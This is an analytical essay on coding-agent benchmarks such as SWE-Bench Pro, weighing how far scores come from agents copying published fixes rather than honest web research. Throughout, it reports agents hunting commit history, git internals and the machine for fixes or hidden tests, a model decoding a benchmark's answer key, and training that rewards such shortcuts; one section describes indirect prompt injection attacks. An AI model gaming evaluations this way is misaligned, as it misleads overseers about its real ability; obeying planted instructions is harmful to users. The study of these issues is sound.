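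Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since they favour private benchmarks like its own. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, an unflattering result for the company. Researchers with no stake in CursorBench also found drops of similar size, in the V2 count and the NVIDIA study below.

A more serious limitation is that the size of the drop depends on the prompt. Jain notes that attempts to find the fix increased when the team told the model to keep working without stopping. Evaluators often give agents instructions like this so that they don't give up early, but these may also encourage them to search for the answer.

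*GameLogicBench* found a difference in the same direction as Cursor's results, but it compared open and closed networks on only 23 tasks, so a single task changes the score by more than four points.

### How 63% copied can mean 14 points lost

Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks and had retrieved the fix in 63% of those passes. It therefore passed 54.9% of all tasks with a retrieved fix and 32.2% without one, and failed the remaining 12.9%.

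Opus 4.8 passed 73.0% of tasks in the strict harness. If it again passed every task it had solved on the open web without retrieving the fix, and again failed every task it had failed there, those earlier solutions account for 32.2 points of the strict score. The other 40.8 points came from tasks it had previously passed by copying. Since it had copied on 54.9% of all tasks, it could solve about three quarters of the copied tasks without retrieving the fix. On this estimate, *r*, the part of the score that only the published fix adds, is about 14 points.

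The V2 count gives a similar result. Of the 351 tasks that the model solved by copying from GitHub, it still solved 237 (68%) after the team blocked GitHub. The 114 it no longer solved are 15.6% of the benchmark, close to the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's test. This count is better evidence in one respect, because it tracks the copied tasks directly and needs no assumption about the others. But the GitHub block may not explain the whole loss, since the team also removed the fixes from the project history in the same round of repairs.

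The assumption behind the Cursor estimate can't be exactly right, because an agent's results vary from run to run. When Liu and Han reran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks with the same setup, 6% to 8% of the outcomes changed. Suppose 10% of Opus 4.8's honest passes failed in the strict run, through bad luck or because the agent could no longer read some documentation. More of the strict score must then have come from copied tasks, and the estimate rises from 74% to 80%. If instead 30% of its earlier failures passed in the strict run, the estimate falls to 67%.

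These errors work in opposite directions and partly cancel out, and the estimate also has a lower limit. Even if Opus 4.8 had passed every task outside the copied group in the strict run, those tasks would supply only 45.1 points of its 73.0. To get the other 27.9 points, it would have to pass 51% of the copied tasks. So if the auditor's count is right, Opus 4.8 solved at least half of the copied tasks when it couldn't retrieve the fix.

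The 14.1-point drop also combines the effects of sealing the history and restricting the network. The strict harness also removed legitimate help, such as documentation and old commits, which makes the drop too large an estimate of *r*. But it left the package-registry leak open, which would make the estimate too small.

### Separating the network from the prompt

In the NVIDIA study, Ludwig and colleagues separated the effect of web access from that of commit history. They removed later commits from every sandbox before they began, so turning the network off removed only web access. They ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, three times per task under each of four conditions. The conditions combined having the network on or off with using the harness's ordinary prompt or the same prompt plus an instruction to produce an original solution.

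That instruction forbids the agent from downloading the project, reading its pull requests, looking at commits outside the current branch or reproducing the project's code from memory, and warns that any solution found with outside help will be thrown out. Three AI judges then read each trajectory and decided by majority vote whether the agent had successfully used a shortcut, which could be a downloaded or remembered fix.

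| Model | Prompt | Resolve rate, network on | Resolve rate, network off | Passed with a shortcut, network on | Passed with a shortcut, network off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Ordinary | 80.6% | 71.2% | 35.7% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Solve it yourself | 73.4% | 73.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Ordinary | 87.7% | 75.1% | 63.9% | 18.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Solve it yourself | 75.3% | 75.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
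| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Ordinary | 89.6% | 76.9% | 72.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Solve it yourself | 76.9% | 79.0% | 5.7% | 6.6% |

With the ordinary prompt, turning off the network lowered scores by 9 to 13 points, although a much larger share of runs had passed with a shortcut. The calculation used for Opus 4.8 suggests that DeepSeek could pass 74% of its shortcut tasks offline, GLM 80% and Qwen 82%. But these percentages include tasks that the model passed by remembering the fix. The judges found that 15% to 26% of offline runs passed with a shortcut, and nearly all of these must have relied on memory, because every attempted download or history search failed.

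All three models solved more tasks in a single attempt with the network on than in three attempts with it off. Qwen solved 89.6% of tasks in one attempt with the network on, but only 83.0% in at least one of three attempts with it off. Unlucky runs on tasks that the models could usually solve therefore don't fully explain the drop.

Telling agents to solve the task themselves had almost the same effect as cutting off their network access. With this instruction and the web open, all three models scored within about two points of their offline results on the ordinary prompt, and the judges found no run in which a download had helped. When agents had the instruction, network access made little difference to their scores, and Qwen did slightly better offline.

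This suggests that most of the original drop came from losing access to the fix rather than to honest web research. It isn't conclusive, because the instruction also bars agents from seeking "hints or information in any way", and agents that follow it might avoid documentation too.

A prompt may not always work this well. Liu and Han found that 71% of their DeepSeek and Qwen runs had fetched the fix, and then began enforcing their offline rule at the network level instead of in the prompt. This suggests the models had not followed the rule when it was only in the prompt. NVIDIA's prompt is longer, lists specific forbidden actions and includes a threat to discard the result, any of which might explain why it worked better.

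Two of the NVIDIA researchers checked the AI judges' verdicts on 400 Qwen runs, 100 from each condition. They agreed with the judges in 87.8% of runs on whether the agent had attempted a shortcut, and in 82% on whether one had succeeded. With the ordinary prompt and the network on, agreement on success was 93%, but 81% would be expected by chance because the researchers found successful shortcuts in 88 of the 100 runs and the judges in 91. Since those counts are close, the high copying rate in this condition still looks sound.

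The judges were less reliable in the other conditions. With the ordinary prompt and no network, they reported 30 successful shortcuts, but the people agreed with only 12, probably because a remembered fix is hard to tell from a derived one. With the added instruction and the network on, the people found 33 successful shortcuts and the judges only 10. The researchers had favoured tasks whose labels differed between conditions, so 33% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the table probably understates how much copying continued after agents received the instruction. The resolve rates, which don't depend on the judges, show that any remaining copying gave agents little advantage over working offline.

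### Which number a leaderboard reader needs

The share of passes that used a copied fix shows how an agent behaves when it can find the answer, while the drop in score when the fix is blocked measures how much the agent depends on it. An agent that copies the fix on 60% of tasks but could have solved all of those without it loses no points when the fix is blocked. An agent that copies on only 10% of tasks but could have solved none of those itself loses ten points.

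A leaderboard reader who wants to know which agent will do best on new bugs needs to know how much the score drops when the fix is blocked or, more simply, the score with the fix blocked. Subtracting every copied pass from the open-web score is a bad substitute because it would give Opus 4.8 a score of 32.2%, less than half of what it scored with the fix blocked.

Blocking access to the known fix can change the order of a leaderboard. In Cursor's full Multilingual table, Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting moves from 15th to 8th of the 18 entries in the strict harness, and Composer 2.5 moves from 9th to last. Many entries are less than a point apart, which is fewer than three tasks, so a change of one or two places means little. But Composer solves over 20 fewer tasks in the strict harness, which puts it clearly below GPT-5.4, while the two tie in the standard harness.

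The company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its model rankings after finding that some models had copied fixes from commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Copying has less effect on an agent's score as its offline score approaches 100%. Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the V2 tasks with the network closed, so opening the network could add at most 0.6 percentage points. The copying rate is still useful for checking whether an agent obeys a rule against looking up answers. It also shows how little an open run can reveal about an agent's ability to write fixes. Opus 4.8 passed 55% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks after retrieving the fix, and those passes alone can't show whether it could have written one.

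Even the drop in score can make copying look more important than it is, because a copied fix can pass tests that a sound original fix would fail, as in the vuls task. OpenAI found that many faulty SWE-Bench Pro tasks have tests of this kind. Among 27 tasks whose instructions the V2 engineers had repaired, every configuration they had tried on the original version had failed 18, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. Some of the 14 points Opus 4.8 lost may therefore come from faults in the tasks, and repeating Cursor's comparison on the repaired versions would show how many.

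## Whether web search helps when there is no answer to find

Turning off web access removes both *r*, the points an agent gains only from the published fix, and *h*, the points it gains from honest web use. Cursor's comparison put *r* at about 14 points for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. A closed-book test loses little if *h* is only a point or two, but if *h* is closer to ten, the test doesn't measure a skill that users rely on and may rank agents wrongly.

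To measure *h*, researchers need tasks where an agent can search the web but can't find the answer there. Some have blocked access to the repository being repaired, while others have written new tasks or given agents a copy of the web from before the tasks existed.

### BeyondSWE with and without search

BeyondSWE is the most direct attempt, because Chen and colleagues looked for tasks that require knowledge from outside the repository. Its 500 tasks come from 246 projects and fall into four families. The cross-repository tasks are bug fixes linked to another project's code or discussions. The specialist-science tasks come from 12 research and engineering packages, such as Biopython, and three experts had to agree that each one requires more than general programming knowledge. In the migration tasks, a new version of a dependency has broken the project and the agent has to adapt the code.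 In the last family, the agent starts with an empty folder and builds a whole project from a written specification.

Eight models attempted the tasks first in OpenHands, an open-source harness, with a command line and a file editor, and then in SearchSWE, which adds a search tool and a page-fetching tool and blocks the target repository. The overall score is the average of the scores on the four task families. With search, seven of the eight models scored higher overall, by 0.3 to 2.6 points, and Qwen3.5-Plus scored 0.7 points lower. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rose from 46.1 to 48.7. Each model also had a separate score for each family, and of these 32 scores, 20 rose, ten fell and two stayed the same.

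| Task family | Tasks | Average change with search, eight models | Range | Change for GPT-5.4 in Codex with a search prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-repository fixes | 200 | +1.3 | -1.0 to +4.5 | +8.9 |
| Specialist science | 72 | +3.4 | -4.2 to +7.5 | +19.4 |
| Dependency migration | 178 | +1.3 | -2.3 to +5.0 | +4.2 |
| Building from a specification | 50 | +0.6 | -5.9 to +4.1 | +0.1 |

The gains for individual models are too small to mean much. One specialist-science task is worth 1.4 points, so the largest gain on these tasks, 7.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro, is about five tasks. Most models improved, which is stronger evidence, but Chen and colleagues also tested seven other models, mostly older ones, and only four of those improved. That brings the total to 11 of 15. If search made no difference, at least that many would improve by chance about 6% of the time. The average gain across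 all 15 models is 1.2 points.

Web access may not account for all of that small gain. The SearchSWE prompts also include advice on how to check what agents find against the local code, which could help an agent whether or not it searches.

The small gain on cross-repository fixes is surprising, since these tasks were supposed to need outside information. However, the eight models solved about 40% or more of them offline. Chen and colleagues found the tasks by looking for pull requests that linked to other sites, then checked that the links were relevant to the issue. A relevant link isn't always needed for the fix, so many of these tasks may be solvable from the repository alone.

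Some models ranked differently with search. Qwen3.5-Plus fell from third offline to fifth with search, while GPT-5.4 rose from sixth to fourth. Supporters of open networks worry about this kind of reversal, but these models were within about two points of each other, so chance could have produced it.

### Prompting an agent to search more

The largest gain in the BeyondSWE results came from a separate comparison of two prompts. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness scored 48.48 with the default prompt and 56.65 with one modelled on SearchSWE's. On specialist science, it went from solving 30 of the 72 tasks to solving 44, a gain that is unlikely to be due to chance.

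The agent could search the web in both conditions of this comparison. Only the prompt changed, and with the new prompt the agent searched about 2.8 times as often. The result therefore doesn't show how much worse GPT-5.4 would do if an evaluator closed the network. It does suggest that agents underuse the web tools they have. If so, comparing open and closed runs under a default prompt would understate *h*. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), a study of 557 real coding sessions, provides some support for this underuse. Only 7.5% of agents' documentation lookups came in response to a failure, so agents seem to seldom turn to documentation when they are stuck.

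The new prompt encouraged searching, but it also asked the agent to verify scientific definitions before changing code, to check which library versions were installed and to treat local files as more authoritative than web pages. All of these instructions might help a careful agent offline. Running the same prompt without web access would have separated their effect from that of web search.

It is also unclear whether agents could find the answers online. SearchSWE filters its own search results, but a filter in the sandbox wouldn't cover Codex's built-in search. If that search could return the original pull requests, an agent that searched 2.8 times as often would also have come across more of them.

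The gain on cross-repository fixes may be partly due to missing results. The 55.17% reported for the search prompt doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 200. Unless it averages several runs, the closest fit is 96 of 174 tasks, compared with 92 of 199 under the default prompt. The agent would then have solved only four more tasks with the search prompt, and most of the 8.9-point gain would come from dividing by a smaller total.

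### How searches go wrong

Chen and colleagues examined three failed runs in detail. One was the weather-data task mentioned earlier, in which the library Siphon had to request data for all stations at once. The agent rightly searched for the source code of the server that handles these requests, but it found a help page whose only guidance was to query the service with "just a timestamp". The agent concluded that it should leave out the station setting. That was partly right, but the hidden tests covered special cases that the server's code handles and the help page doesn't mention.

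In another run, the agent applied advice for the wrong version of a library. The project, behave-django, ran on an old version of Django, but the agent assumed a newer one and searched accordingly, when a single command would have shown the installed version. It changed the set-up function `_pre_setup` to a class method, as in newer versions, but the old version needed an instance method, so the test suite stopped working.

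The last run involved validate-pyproject, a tool that checks the settings of Python projects. The agent had to add support for another tool, repo-review, which groups its checks into "families". The agent used that word in its search, and the results included pages about building components in the design program Revit, software for reviewing legal documents and a workforce agency in Maryland. The agent fell back on a generic way of registering plug-ins. This registered the same plug-in twice, and a test failed because it expected only one.

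Chen and colleagues say the unrelated pages in the last case contaminated the agent's context. The evidence for that is thin, since the first search result was the correct page and the agent's mistake had nothing to do with Revit or legal software. The Django case is more informative because the agent didn't check the local version of the library before using a pattern from the web, even though SearchSWE's instructions already tell agents to do so.

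These cases help explain why the models that made more search calls did not consistently gain more on the specialist-science tasks and on building from a specification. They don't show that searching does harm, because an agent working offline might have failed all three tasks too.

### Network access on newly written tasks

Ludwig and colleagues tested the same three models with the same two prompts on SWE-bench Multilingual and on DeepSWE, whose tasks have no published fix. On DeepSWE, they ran each of the 113 tasks three times per condition.

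| Model | Prompt | Network on | Network off | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Ordinary | 44.5% | 40.1% | +4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Ordinary | 65.5% | 64.0% | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Ordinary | 62.2% | 57.8% | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Solve it yourself | 44.5% | 44.8% | -0.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Solve it yourself | 59.9% | 64.9% | -5.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Solve it yourself | 59.9% | 58.7% | +1.2 |

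With the ordinary prompt, network access added 1.5 to 4.4 points, much less than the 9 to 13 points it added on the older SWE-bench Multilingual, where agents could download the fix. The difference is further evidence that most of the gain on SWE-bench Multilingual came from copying.

It is less clear that network access helped at all on DeepSWE. Each score comes from 339 runs, so GLM's gain of 1.5 points is five runs, and chance alone could easily move the difference between two such scores by three or four points. With the added prompt, which banned outside information, GLM scored five points lower with the network on. That drop gives a rough idea of the noise, because agents that obeyed the ban had little use for the network. Because of the ban, the bottom half of the table can't show that documentation is useless.

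Reading documentation also doesn't account for all of the gains under the ordinary prompt. AI judges found that material from the project's public repository had helped the agent in 6% to 11% of runs with the network on. The repository didn't contain the fix, but later versions of the code might contain clues that a developer working at the time wouldn't have had.

A closed network can also lower a score because the agent wastes effort trying to connect. With the ordinary prompt and the network off, agents still tried to reach the project's public code in 40% to 69% of runs. DeepSeek scored 40.1% in that condition. When the prompt told it to solve the task itself, it scored 44.8% offline, slightly more than with the network on. DeepSeek may therefore have seemed to benefit from web access only because it kept trying a connection that didn't work when offline. Qwen, however, scored 3.5 points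 higher with the network on than in its better offline condition.

These runs also tested a limited form of web access. With only mini-SWE-agent's command line, an agent has to guess a page's address or query a search site with `curl`. An agent with a proper search tool might gain more.

### Search over a dated copy of the web

A newer experiment, *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), avoids several of these problems. It has 26 long engineering tasks written by experts, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. Agents get four to 18 hours per task and are scored on how well the result performs. The search tools cover only a stored copy of the web from 1 October 2026, before the tasks became public, so the solutions aren't in it.

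Five models attempted every task eight times with search and eight times without. The prompts differed only in a short passage on web access. Search raised the average reward by 0.003 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.011 to 0.018.

Only 13% of the runs that could use the web did so, so the result measures the effect of offering search rather than using it. Search could have helped those few runs substantially while barely changing the average. If the true average effect were at the top of the interval and came entirely from those runs, they would have gained about 0.14 each on average.

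Cole and colleagues dealt with this in a follow-up on five of the tasks, in which they told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to research earlier work before writing any code. A control group without web access got the same instruction but could use only the model's own knowledge and what was in the sandbox. Because both groups got the instruction, the follow-up provides the comparison missing from the Codex result. Agents with web access searched in 79 of 80 runs, but their average score was the same as the control group's, give or take 0.035.

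The researchers also looked at what agents found in 363 runs that used the web, including some from outside the main comparison. Web material changed the final result in 110 of them. It helped in 72, and in most of the rest its effect was unclear. The most useful finds were small facts. In one run, Opus had already planned a faster program for a graphics chip but needed to look up the exact syntax of an instruction. Nine minutes after doing so, it had a faster working version. In others, GPT-6.1 Sol found missing function signatures for the database DuckDB and soon had a working connection to it.

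Larger ideas from the web were less valuable, mostly because the models could already come up with them offline. Of the 180 web ideas used in final results, 132 also appeared in the same model's offline runs. Methods that were new to the models sometimes didn't suit the task or hardware. One agent built a substitute for a mathematical function, found it was 2% to 20% slower on its chip, and abandoned it.

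This is the best evidence so far that strong models can score almost as well without web access, but it applies to a particular kind of task. Cole and colleagues accepted tasks only if a lot of engineering remained after an agent had adapted the public methods. Agents in both groups also had to use the software already installed, so they couldn't benefit from searching for a better library. Results might differ for tasks that depend on a single missing fact.

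### Dependency upgrades

Upgrading a library looks like a good example of such a task, because the agent has to learn what changed between versions. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces DepBench, a benchmark built from 203 upgrades that had broken real projects. The paper reports that one of BeyondSWE's migration tasks was actually a repair to the scoring of multiple-choice questions, and that some task descriptions risked revealing which functions to use. Such descriptions would leave an agent with less to look up, so BeyondSWE may understate the value of search for migrations.

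DepBench gives agents no instructions beyond the requested upgrade. They can download packages and read documentation, but they can't open the online copy of the repository under repair or its pull requests. Ten combinations of model and harness attempted each task once. Agents consulted documentation, release notes or migration guides in 30% of runs, and inspected the dependency's code or interface inside the sandbox in 72%. An agent that has downloaded the new version can often see what changed by reading its code.

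Harnesses that led agents to read more documentation didn't necessarily do better. GPT-5.5 passed 99 tasks in Codex, where it consulted documentation in 97 runs, and 100 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, where it did so in 18. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 57 tasks in both Claude Code and Copilot CLI, though it consulted documentation in 120 runs in the first and 48 in the second. The harnesses differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled test of documentation, but the similar pass counts suggest that reading more of it didn't help a lot.

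Many agents failed because they didn't apply a change everywhere it was needed. In one task, a new version of a GitLab library stored IDs as a larger integer type, a change clearly documented in its migration guide. Two agents updated part of the code but left a helper function that converted the IDs back to the smaller type. An agent that found the guide would still have had to trace the change through the whole project.

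The guide could have mattered more in another task. A new version of the query language Gremlin raises an error when a sum exceeds the largest allowed integer. Its upgrade guide explains this, but two agents wrote extra code to preserve the old behaviour, which was wrong for the new version.

Luo, He and colleagues then gave agents short instructions to read the documentation or code for the correct version, find every affected place and test the result. With these instructions, GPT-5.5 passed 115 tasks instead of 100 in Copilot CLI, and 105 instead of 99 in Codex. Because the instructions cover more than reading documentation, documentation may account for only a small part of the improvement.

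### Tasks that need a lookup

Honest web use seems to matter most when the agent needs a fact that is in neither the sandbox nor the model's memory. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) supports the point about the sandbox. Agents that could read a project's source code did no better with short descriptions of the code than with the issue alone. This held for both a weak and a strong model across ten repositories.

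Some of the evidence on memory comes from an older code-generation study, summarised in *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026), in which retrieving documentation raised recall on functions the model hadn't seen before from 9.03 to 18.30. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) tested agents on unfamiliar programming languages. Without the tool for searching the language's documentation, accuracy fell sharply, because agents often used up their allowed steps browsing for what they needed. Documentation alone didn't help much; agents also had to run code to check that they had understood it.

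A typical SWE-bench task is a poor test of this skill because the project is well known, the sandbox contains the installed dependencies, and the issue usually describes the faulty behaviour. On these tasks, the available experiments suggest that *h* is well below *r*, at most a few points and possibly close to zero. If so, the closed-book score better estimates what the agent can do on a new bug of the same kind.

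Search could be much more useful when a library or service has changed since the model was trained, or when a scientific package follows a convention the model doesn't know. BeyondSWE's specialist-science tasks gained the most from search on average, but they are the second-smallest family of tasks, so their results are among the noisiest.

In *WebCode*, Ahn, Cammany and Sridhar (2026) built a test around this kind of gap. They work at Exa, which sells web search to coding-agent companies. They chose libraries with releases after 1 August 2025 that had changed or added at least three functions, and dropped any release whose changes a model already knew. They then wrote tasks that depended on the new behaviour and discarded any that either of two leading models could still solve without searching. This left 33 tasks in nine languages.

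Models with search did better than models without it, but the researchers had almost guaranteed that by removing the tasks models could do offline. The benchmark can compare how well agents search, but it can't measure how often real work depends on searching. Like other benchmarks built on recent material, it will also need regular replacement as newer models are trained on those releases.

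## Whether an agent tested offline behaves like the one people use

An agent may work differently without web access, even where access adds few points to its score. A closed-book test removes a tool that many users leave on, so evaluators can't see how well the agent would use it. The agent may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently. If web access is restored, evaluators can see how the agent uses it, but an agent that suspects a test can then search for the answers.

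### What an agent without web access can't show

A closed-book test can't show whether an agent knows when to look something up, because even an agent that would have checked the web has to guess.

An agent tested offline also can't be misled by bad advice from the web. In one of the failed BeyondSWE runs, the agent applied a pattern meant for a newer version of Django and broke the project's tests. Users need to know how often an agent does this, but an offline score doesn't measure it.

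The advice can also be hostile. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent is likely to read, such as a web page telling it to run a harmful command. The agent reads the page and the user's request as text in the same stream, and may obey both. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) includes 30 such attacks, hidden in emails, files and web pages. Seven succeeded against Codex (23.3%) and five against Claude Code (16.7%). That difference is too small to call either agent safer, and Claude Code's resistance came with a substantial loss of useful work.

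Other tests have found much higher rates. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites success rates of 50% to 80% for attacks on coding agents that people already use, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Rates depend heavily on the attacks chosen, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would be harmed.

But this is a weak argument for opening the network on a bug-fixing benchmark. An agent researching a Django bug will rarely land on a hostile page, and the hidden tests wouldn't detect the harm if it did. The attack also doesn't need the live web. The survey describes a flaw in Copilot that let text in a project's own files, including the documentation of its dependencies, make the agent run commands. An evaluator can plant such a file in a closed sandbox and see what the agent does, which is safer and more informative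 than waiting for the agent to come across a hostile page.

### V2's comparison of harnesses

If the harness, the software around the model, hardly affects results, a closed test in a simple harness should be a fair guide to the product people use. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* provides some evidence for this. It tested three open-weight models on all 642 tasks in three harnesses. The first, mini-SWE-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit.

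| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The team then found that the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the rest was unexplained variation between runs.

The 0.3% is small partly because nearly every run passed, so there was little variation to explain. Even switching models accounted for only 2.7%. The average also hides the difference for Inkling, which solved 48 fewer tasks in Pi than in OpenCode.

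Harnesses made a bigger difference to cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) per solved task in Pi and twice as many in mini-SWE-agent, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three harnesses. A buyer who estimated Kimi K3's cost from the mini-SWE-agent runs could expect to pay twice what it would cost in Pi.

All nine combinations ran with the network closed, so these results don't settle whether a closed test gives a misleading measure of the product. They show that strong models fix these bugs about equally well with different file tools and time limits, but they can't show what happens when one harness has a good search tool and another has none. Supporters of whole-system testing can cite Terminal-Bench, where one model's scores varied widely between harnesses with web access, but those harnesses also differed in many other ways.

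### Agents that look for an answer with the network off

The other kind of drift starts with how the agent interprets its situation. In November 2026, Gui tested nine models on 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video tool FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The tasks came from a private training pipeline and are not in any public benchmark. Gui chose tasks that models solved only some of the time, reasoning that these are at the limit of what the models can do.

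Each model attempted each task three times in a sandbox with no network access. Gui had removed all later commits from the history. The agents could read and search the code but not edit it, and had to finish with a proposed solution.

Nearly every model looked for the existing fix anyway. Agents usually tried to solve the task themselves first and started searching when they got stuck. They checked the project's history for later commits, then Git's internal storage, and then the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did this while working on a timing bug in a Linux network driver. It reasoned that benchmarks often copy a repository at an old commit and may leave the fix in the copy. After several searches and a failed connection, it stopped looking and wrote its plan.

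On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, the two MiniMax models each looked for the answer on nine, while Kimi K2.7 did so on none, excluding one query about installed packages that Gui suggests treating as ordinary work on a build failure. A single attempt in any of the three runs was enough for a task to count, so these counts are generous.

Models tried to search more often on harder tasks. None searched when asked to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice or add a file-type label in FFmpeg. On the LLVM task where results had varied most, seven of the eight non-Claude models searched. Gui uses this variation to measure difficulty, which is imperfect because a task that every model always fails would also show no variation. Still, an agent that immediately sees the whole fix has little reason to search for it.

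### Why Opus 4.8 looked clean in one study and not in another

Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception in Gui's test. In 60 runs, the only behavior flagged was the same kind of package query on the same build failure. Yet a few months earlier, Jain had found that Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in most of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro.

Gui recorded failed attempts to get the fix as well as successful ones, and Opus 4.8 made none. The blocked network doesn't explain this, because it would have stopped Opus 4.8 from getting the fix but not from trying. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer behave as earlier ones did, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Cursor's audit covered the same model.

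The read-only setting is a more promising explanation. An agent that can edit code and run tests finds out when its fix doesn't work, and in Gui's runs, agents tended to start searching when their honest attempts stalled. Opus 4.8 couldn't try its patches, so it may have found out less often that it was stuck. It might also have treated the request for a plan like a colleague's request for ordinary advice.

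The tasks may also have mattered. Many of the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks left out something the hidden tests required, which gave an agent a good reason to look at the real fix. Prompts are a third possibility. Cursor saw more attempts when it told the model to keep working without stopping, whereas Gui's instructions put the agent in planning mode.

The other models in Gui's study had the same tasks, prompt and read-only mode as Opus 4.8, and nearly all of them searched. These conditions could therefore explain why Opus 4.8 behaved differently in the two studies, but not why it differed from the other models in Gui's. My best guess, which the results fit but don't establish, is that Opus 4.8 looks up fixes only when a task gives it a reason to. Rerunning it on Gui's tasks with editing allowed, and then with the network open, would test this.

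### How closing the network changes the search

Ludwig and colleagues measured the same habit in agents that could edit code. On SWE-bench Multilingual with the ordinary prompt, their AI judges found at least one shortcut attempt in 58.7% to 91.0% of offline runs, depending on the model. The range was almost the same with the network on, but the agents looked in different places. Each cell below gives the share of runs with the network on, then off.

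| Model | Any attempt | Project's online copy | Later commits in the sandbox | Memory | Other, such as local files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7% → 58.7% | 30.2% → 25.4% | 33.8% → 38.0% | 27.3% → 43.6% | 14.1% → 27.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% → 83.3% | 65.3% → 57.7% | 18.2% → 31.3% | 24.1% → 43.9% | 20.3% → 37.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1% → 91.0% | 67.8% → 66.1% | 19.8% → 38.7% | 32.8% → 57.2% | 33.9% → 54.8% |

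Removing web access changes how an agent works as well as which tools it has. Offline, it spends more of its run searching the machine and trying to reconstruct the fix from memory than it does when people use it with the web on.

The overall attempt rates look sound for Qwen, the only model whose runs people checked. In 100 of its offline runs with the ordinary prompt, the researchers found attempts in 82 and the judges found them in 91. But the rates depend on what counts as an attempt. The NVIDIA judges counted listing every commit in the repository as an attempt, while Gui treats it as normal engineering, so Gui's rule would give lower rates.

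Telling agents to write their own solution cut attempts to between 9.4% and 14.2%, whether the network was on or off. Such instructions don't work equally well on every model. When Adams and colleagues added a shorter instruction to SWE-Bench Pro, it reduced cheating by an especially cheating-prone version of Poolside's model but didn't eliminate it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 test by the evaluator METR in which adding "Please do not cheat" left the cheating rate at 80%.

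An effective instruction also creates a new difference between test and use. Few users tell their agents not to read a project's pull requests or install its latest release, so an agent given that instruction will work differently from theirs.

### Clues that give a test away

In Cursor's `jq` case, the sandbox had a copy of `jq` newer than the fix, which showed the agent that a fix existed. Closing the network would have made the fix harder to find but left this clue in place. Installing software from the time of the bug would have removed it.

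The agent's reasoning was sound and would be useful outside a test. If a user reports a bug that no longer occurs in the current release, a good agent should notice and suggest an upgrade. An agent can infer that a fix exists without inferring that it is being tested, though the first inference can lead to the second.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish whether the task or the environment makes an agent suspect that it is being tested. Suspicion caused by the task does little harm to the test's validity if users set the same tasks, because the agent will be just as suspicious when they use it. SWE-bench doesn't meet that condition, because users seldom ask an agent to fix a bug in an old copy of Django that the developers fixed years ago.

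One experiment suggests that evaluators can make everyday coding tests hard for models to recognise as tests. The researchers took records of the UK AI Security Institute's own work in Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and had models do them again in a simulated environment. They showed models a real record and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at spotting the difference.

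An agent that recognises a test may look for the answer key. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and tried to find and decode the answers. It succeeded in two runs and failed in 16.

Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave worse. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. This is the same model that searched for the fix in Gui's Linux task. The episodes may have differed in other ways, and the paper reports no systematic effect on outcomes. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that a model will always cheat, or always behave well, when it recognises a test.

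### Whether agents learn the habit in training

Gui describes looking for the fix as a "learned shortcut". Developers train many coding models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever it did in the runs that passed. If the training sandbox contains the fix, runs that find it pass more often, so training strengthens searching as well as coding. The model then keeps searching in sandboxes that don't contain the fix.

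A jump in the SWE-Bench Pro score of Poolside's Laguna M.1 model may be an example. During reinforcement learning, the score rose by about 20 points over a weekend, putting the model ahead of much larger ones on the leaderboard. The jump led Poolside to discover that later commits in the repository history were leaking solutions. After the team removed those commits, the agent looked for solutions on GitHub, in web archives and in package registries.

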